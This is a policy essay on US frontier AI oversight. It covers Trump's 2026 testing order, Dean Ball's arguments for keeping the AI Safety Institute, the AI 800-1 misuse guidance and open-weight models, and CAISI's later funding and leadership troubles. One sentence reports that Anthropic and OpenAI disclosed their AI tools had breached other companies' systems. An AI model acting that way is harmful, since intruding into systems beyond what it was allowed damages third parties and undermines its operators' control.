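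Ball's complaint about secrecy is partly right. The order lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and tells agencies to share their assessments "as appropriate", so a company need not be left guessing, but its engineers might be, and the public would be. Ball suspected, at least half-jokingly, that officials wanted to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26 operations. A threshold based on what a model can do would be preferable, but it is hard to define one.

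Defenders have a good answer to his question about the 30 days. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* interprets the period as a head start for the government to secure critical infrastructure before attackers get similar abilities. The period could then be useful even if the model became no safer, as long as hospitals and power companies did. Other parts of the order fit this reading, since they set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws and tell officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect infrastructure.

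Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's at the time, was glad the order existed and worried less than Ball about licensing. But he agreed with Ball about the secrecy and wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to do the core testing. He noted that companies already publish results on biological and cyber risks without revealing the test questions, so the government could limit secrecy mostly to its own questions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, defended the order, arguing that 30 days would not delay releases. He also pointed to the clause against licensing and said he did not believe Trump would allow a licensing regime. That assurance is a weak safeguard because the system might outlast Trump's presidency.

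The policy analyst Neil Chilson found a more practical problem. The order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's input on which partners may have it after the 30 days. Without an end date, even a voluntary process can delay a release that no one has refused. Companies that sell to the government, or hope to, may also feel that they can't decline to take part.

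### Can the government look without deciding?

On paper, Biden's order shows that the government can require reports without gaining the power to block releases. Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule let Commerce delay or forbid a release, and Commerce collected its survey without acquiring that power, though a year under one administration is a short trial. But section 4.4 directed Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training, release and use of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who suspected that reporting was a first step toward regulation could point to that section.

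In early 2026, however, the Pentagon wanted to remove limits in its contract with Anthropic that barred the use of Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that operate without a human. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, which might have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without those limits. Trump instead banned Claude from government systems, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

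In *Clawed*, his essay on the dispute of March 2026, Ball wrote that the military probably should not accept policy limits like these from a supplier, but that it could simply have cancelled the contract. He considered Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor an attack on private property, and he warned readers not to assume that "democratic" control of AI means control by the government.

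The government did all this without a reporting duty. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that the government had also vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to widen access to its Mythos model before the June order. So withholding information from the government does not protect companies very well, because officials can use contracts, threats and informal pressure. Ball could reply that a government willing to behave like this should not also have a file on every company's training plans and security. That seems right, but it is as much a reason to limit what officials may do with reports as a reason not to collect them.

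Ball supports some government involvement. In a March 2026 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), he said oversight of frontier companies should resemble banking regulation, which applies to the institution rather than to each product. He was also willing to use the DPA to give the government priority access to computing power in an emergency. The banking comparison is useful, but it implies stricter oversight than it may seem to. Bank examiners do not approve every loan, but they see the books because they have the power to act on what they find, including by closing the bank as a last resort.

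As of early December 2026, no federal law or rule requires developers to report on their frontier models or submit them for testing before release. The June order's system is voluntary, as are the safety commitments companies have made to the White House. Representative Lori Trahan wants a law requiring the largest companies to publish and follow safety plans, accept outside audits and let whistleblowers speak. Ball agreed with her that frontier AI is a federal responsibility, but he wants a federal law to override state ones.

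No such federal law exists yet. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that after Trump signed the June order, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said Congress should now address catastrophic risk without ceding ground to China or restricting free expression. Some people would go much further and require the approval before release that Ball fears. Debating Ball in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that developers of superintelligence should have to satisfy independent scientists that it is safe enough, as drug companies do with medicines. Supporters of such approval think it would be worse if the government could see a dangerous model coming and do nothing about it.

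## Should the AI Safety Institute have been kept?

Ball published his defence of AISI in March 2025, just after the institute nearly lost almost all of its staff. On Trump's first day, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees. These are mostly people who recently joined the civil service or changed jobs within it, and they are much easier to fire than their colleagues. Nearly everyone at AISI was on probation because the institute was so new.

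Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing in February to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its employees, and described AISI as gutted. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the institute was effectively finished. But the personnel office clarified that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone, and AISI narrowly avoided the major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left.

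### Ball's case for keeping it

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that a government that did not assess dangers such as engineered diseases and large cyberattacks would have little point. AISI was already assessing them. It had strong technical staff and agreements to test models before release, and it had no power to regulate. Ball thought that if Trump abolished it, the government would have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere almost immediately, which he guessed was not worth the effort. He did not estimate the cost, but AISI's main assets, a few dozen specialists and the companies' willingness to work with them, would have been hard to replace quickly.

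He also had to persuade Republicans who thought AISI existed to make AI "woke". As far as he knew, it had not published any document he would describe that way. He said its staff mostly worried about catastrophes, and that people with that worry tend not to prioritize bias or misinformation, which he saw as NIST's preoccupations.

AISI's guidance mostly supports his view. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is about people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, and it has long appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. It also covers sexual abuse images. It contains little that could be called a social agenda beyond a glossary entry that mentions "discriminatory outputs", which comes from Biden's order, and a line recommending the RMF for other risks.

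Some critics said the catastrophic risks were science fiction. Ball called this "among the laziest and most irresponsible motifs in AI policy discourse" and cited two system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model. OpenAI wrote in its card for Deep Research, an online research tool, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, which the company reserves for models with more dangerous abilities. Ball argued that anyone who calls such risks fiction must think the companies are wrong or lying, and ought to explain why.

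A sceptic could answer that a company has something to gain from describing its product as frighteningly powerful. Doing well on a biology test is also a long way from making a pathogen. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) warned that cheap early tests can suggest dangers that more realistic ones do not confirm. These objections may weaken Ball's evidence of danger, but they help his case for AISI because they are good reasons to want a tester who does not work for the company.

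Anthropic's prediction came true in a limited sense. Tests of its later model Claude Opus 4 could not rule out that it might help novices make bioweapons, though they did not demonstrate that it would, and the company added safeguards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The cyberattack risk is no longer only a prediction. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Ball had been thinking of malicious people using AI rather than accidents at the developers, but these breaches still make the label "science fiction" hard to defend.

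Ball noted that bioterrorism is surprisingly rare and that technology takes time to spread, and he did not say disaster was close. He still thought onerous restrictions on models could backfire.

### The hospital that cannot tell what a "good job" is

Ball had a second, more ambitious reason for wanting AISI to have more money. He asks his reader to imagine being the chief technology officer of a hospital who wants an AI system, perhaps one that can operate a computer by itself, to update health records and handle routine paperwork. The officer needs to know how often the system makes mistakes and on which tasks. The state's hospital regulator has issued guidance, but it amounts to telling hospitals to do a "good job" and write a report on how they will do it, when neither the hospital nor the regulator knows what a good job means.

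Businesses cannot tell how to comply, and regulators can't describe compliance in measurable terms, so the regulators ask for reports. Ball calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. He thinks the answer is better measurement, which is what NIST and AISI are for.

Ball wanted task-based evaluations, which give the model a piece of work to finish. His examples were SWE-Bench Verified, which used software engineering tasks, and RE-Bench, which used machine-learning research. Many AI evaluations work more like exams. FrontierMath, for example, sets extremely hard mathematics problems, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can keep a patient's file in order.

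To test a system for the hospital, evaluators might give it a thousand invented patient visits to write up and count how often it recorded the wrong dose. The hospital could compare this error rate across products and with that of its own clerks. A regulator could set a maximum error rate instead of requiring a written report.

Ball accepted that AISI could never write such tests for every industry. He wanted it to release free software for building them, publish guidelines for the people who build them, and perhaps pay for a few in selected industries. Private groups would do most of the rest. He mentioned that the Coalition for Health AI had already started this work, though he had not vetted it closely. He also expected AI systems to get better at writing evaluations, so that one day a business might get a test made for its own needs.

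The weakest part of this argument is the claim that European paperwork adds 5 to 17 per cent to the cost of "any corporate use of AI". The essay does not say who made the estimate or how, so there is little reason to rely on it. The claim also seems too general, because the European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. A firm drafting marketing emails would face far less paperwork than one screening job applicants. The hospital would still have a real problem even if the true figure were much lower.

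A commenter on the essay raised a better objection. He would keep AISI more narrowly focused, because focused organisations are more likely to succeed, and would let existing regulators pay for tests in their own fields unless an industry was critical to national security. This is very close to Ball's own complaint about the Biden administration, since an institute that begins with bioweapons and moves on to hospital records is also broadening its mission. Ball's plan is more disciplined than "everything is everything", because the work is always measurement, but measuring every task in the economy is still a lot of work for about 30 people.

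### An argument over open models

Ball had already tried to change AISI's work from outside. In July 2024, AISI published a first draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on misuse. In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024) complained that the draft treated open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as "something of an inconvenient afterthought".

By his count, nine of the draft's 14 example safeguards could not be used with an open-weight model. For instance, a developer that has given its model away cannot cut off a user who misuses it. A tenth safeguard advised developers to consider when releasing the weights was appropriate, since they could do little to reverse it. Only the remaining four, all steps in training before release, were available to every developer. The draft also had an objective about preventing model theft, which makes little sense for a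 model that the developer gives away.

Ball conceded that open models involve "hypothetical security tradeoffs", but said nobody could attribute a major security incident to one. He asked for advice for developers of open models, such as how to stop people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, made a similar complaint and wanted AISI to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools.

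The January 2025 redraft addressed most of this. It replaced the objective on theft with one on unauthorised access, whose title included the words "if necessary". The list of safeguards now included training methods that make protections harder to remove through later training, as Ball had requested. For models already released, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested collecting reports of misuse and working with the websites that host the models. It also told developers to assess marginal risk.

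NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says more than 70 experts had sent comments, so Ball can't take all the credit. The AI Alliance, an industry group that supports open models, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations too.

AISI kept the warning about releasing weights in nearly the same words, and added that developers might first offer a model through their own servers and see what happens. The warning is true, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, though anyone who wants AISI to encourage open release will dislike it. Several other safeguards on the list still require control over who uses the model. On the whole, AISI, which Ball would defend two months later, gave him a good answer.

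### Is a body without powers harmless?

Ball wrote that AISI's lack of regulatory powers made "most (though not all)" of his political economy concerns moot. He did not say which concerns remained, but his earlier writing suggests an obvious one. He had complained that states were writing NIST's RMF into their AI laws, even though it was voluntary too.

The same could have happened to AI 800-1. If a state had passed a law in the autumn of 2024 requiring developers to adopt every safeguard in the first draft, an open-weight developer could not, by Ball's count, have complied with nine of them. The state would in effect have banned open release of the models the law covered, using a list from an agency that had never imposed a requirement on anyone. Ball presumably saw this danger, since he spent time correcting a voluntary document.

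His hospital plan depends on the same process, since he wants regulators to use AISI's tools to write "more objective and specific rules". His objection must therefore be to vague federal work becoming law, not to all voluntary federal work becoming law. That is reasonable, because a hospital can pass or fail a test of dosage errors, while nobody can say when it has consulted enough affected communities. But a precise test can also do damage if it measures the wrong thing or if a legislator makes passing it a condition of getting a licence, because businesses will still have to satisfy it.

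So I would not call a testing body harmless just because it lacks powers.

But abolishing AISI would not have removed this danger, because NIST published the RMF ten months before AISI existed and could keep writing guidance without it. State legislators would have to read the guidance they borrow, or a federal law would have to override theirs, which Ball also wants.

### Abolish it, narrow it or give it powers

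Few people publicly argued in detail for abolishing the institute, but the administration's mood in early 2025 was hostile. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios noted that AISI employees had not been invited, and that it was unclear whether officials were targeting the institute for its work or because its staff were the easiest to fire.

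The best argument for closing the institute is that companies already test their own models and other agencies know more about weapons, so a federal tester adds little except a starting point for regulation. But the companies have a stake in the results of their tests. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also told Meyer that the savings from closing it would be "trivial". Even Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted "light-touch" standards for the world to follow, which he would have needed somebody to write.

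Confining AISI to national security is a more serious alternative. Britain did something like it in February 2025, when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation. A narrow institute is easier for Republicans to support and to run on a small budget, but the hospital and its regulator would have to find their tests elsewhere. Ball's urgent case for AISI requires only the narrow version, and with so little money it seems sensible to do the national security work properly first.

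Others want a much stronger body. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff, a highly secure computing centre and a director who could warn the President directly. The centre would need high security because some tests require a model's weights, and a government that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. Under the proposal, the White House would also study whether the body needs legal powers to demand information after an incident, obtain models for testing or oversee large computing clusters.

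The case for such powers is that a developer with a worrying model, or one in a hurry, can refuse voluntary testing. But a tester that can compel access may get less candour from engineers, and it would raise again all the concerns about regulators that Ball had set aside. The proposal recommends studying the powers and reporting to Congress, with safeguards, rather than granting them at once.

### What became of it

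A month after the institute became CAISI in June 2025, the AI Action Plan gave it much of what Ball had asked for, at least on paper. Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to test frontier models for national-security risks, assess Chinese models, and help other federal agencies learn to run their own evaluations.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called its budget "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed an amendment for five times as much, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee vote did not make the bill law, so CAISI still had no statutory protection.

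| Body or proposal | Money per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| House bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

Even with the loan that supplements it, the appropriation is not much more than AISI started with, so Ball has mostly not got his way on funding.

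Leadership has been worse. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

By November 2026 the body had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it "tiny", reported that staff had left, and put its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The government finished a separate framework for voluntary testing in August, following Trump's June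 order, but had still not made it public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable. A report explaining how a model helped with a nerve agent should not be published online, and officials can act on findings that the public never sees. But if a test is kept secret, the hospital cannot use it and private evaluators cannot build on it.

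Parts of Ball's longer-term plan have gone ahead. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that uses its own unreleased data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). DualChem is much closer to the urgent half of Ball's case than to hospital paperwork. The independent evaluators he hoped for, however, remain scarce. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by firms they choose.

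ABC News also reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or the industry's wishes could now shape the centre's findings, while others think being closer to Trump could bring it influence and money. Ball's March 2025 essay did not ask Congress to protect AISI by law. He worried that a testing body could have too much power over companies, and said less about whether it would be independent enough from the President.
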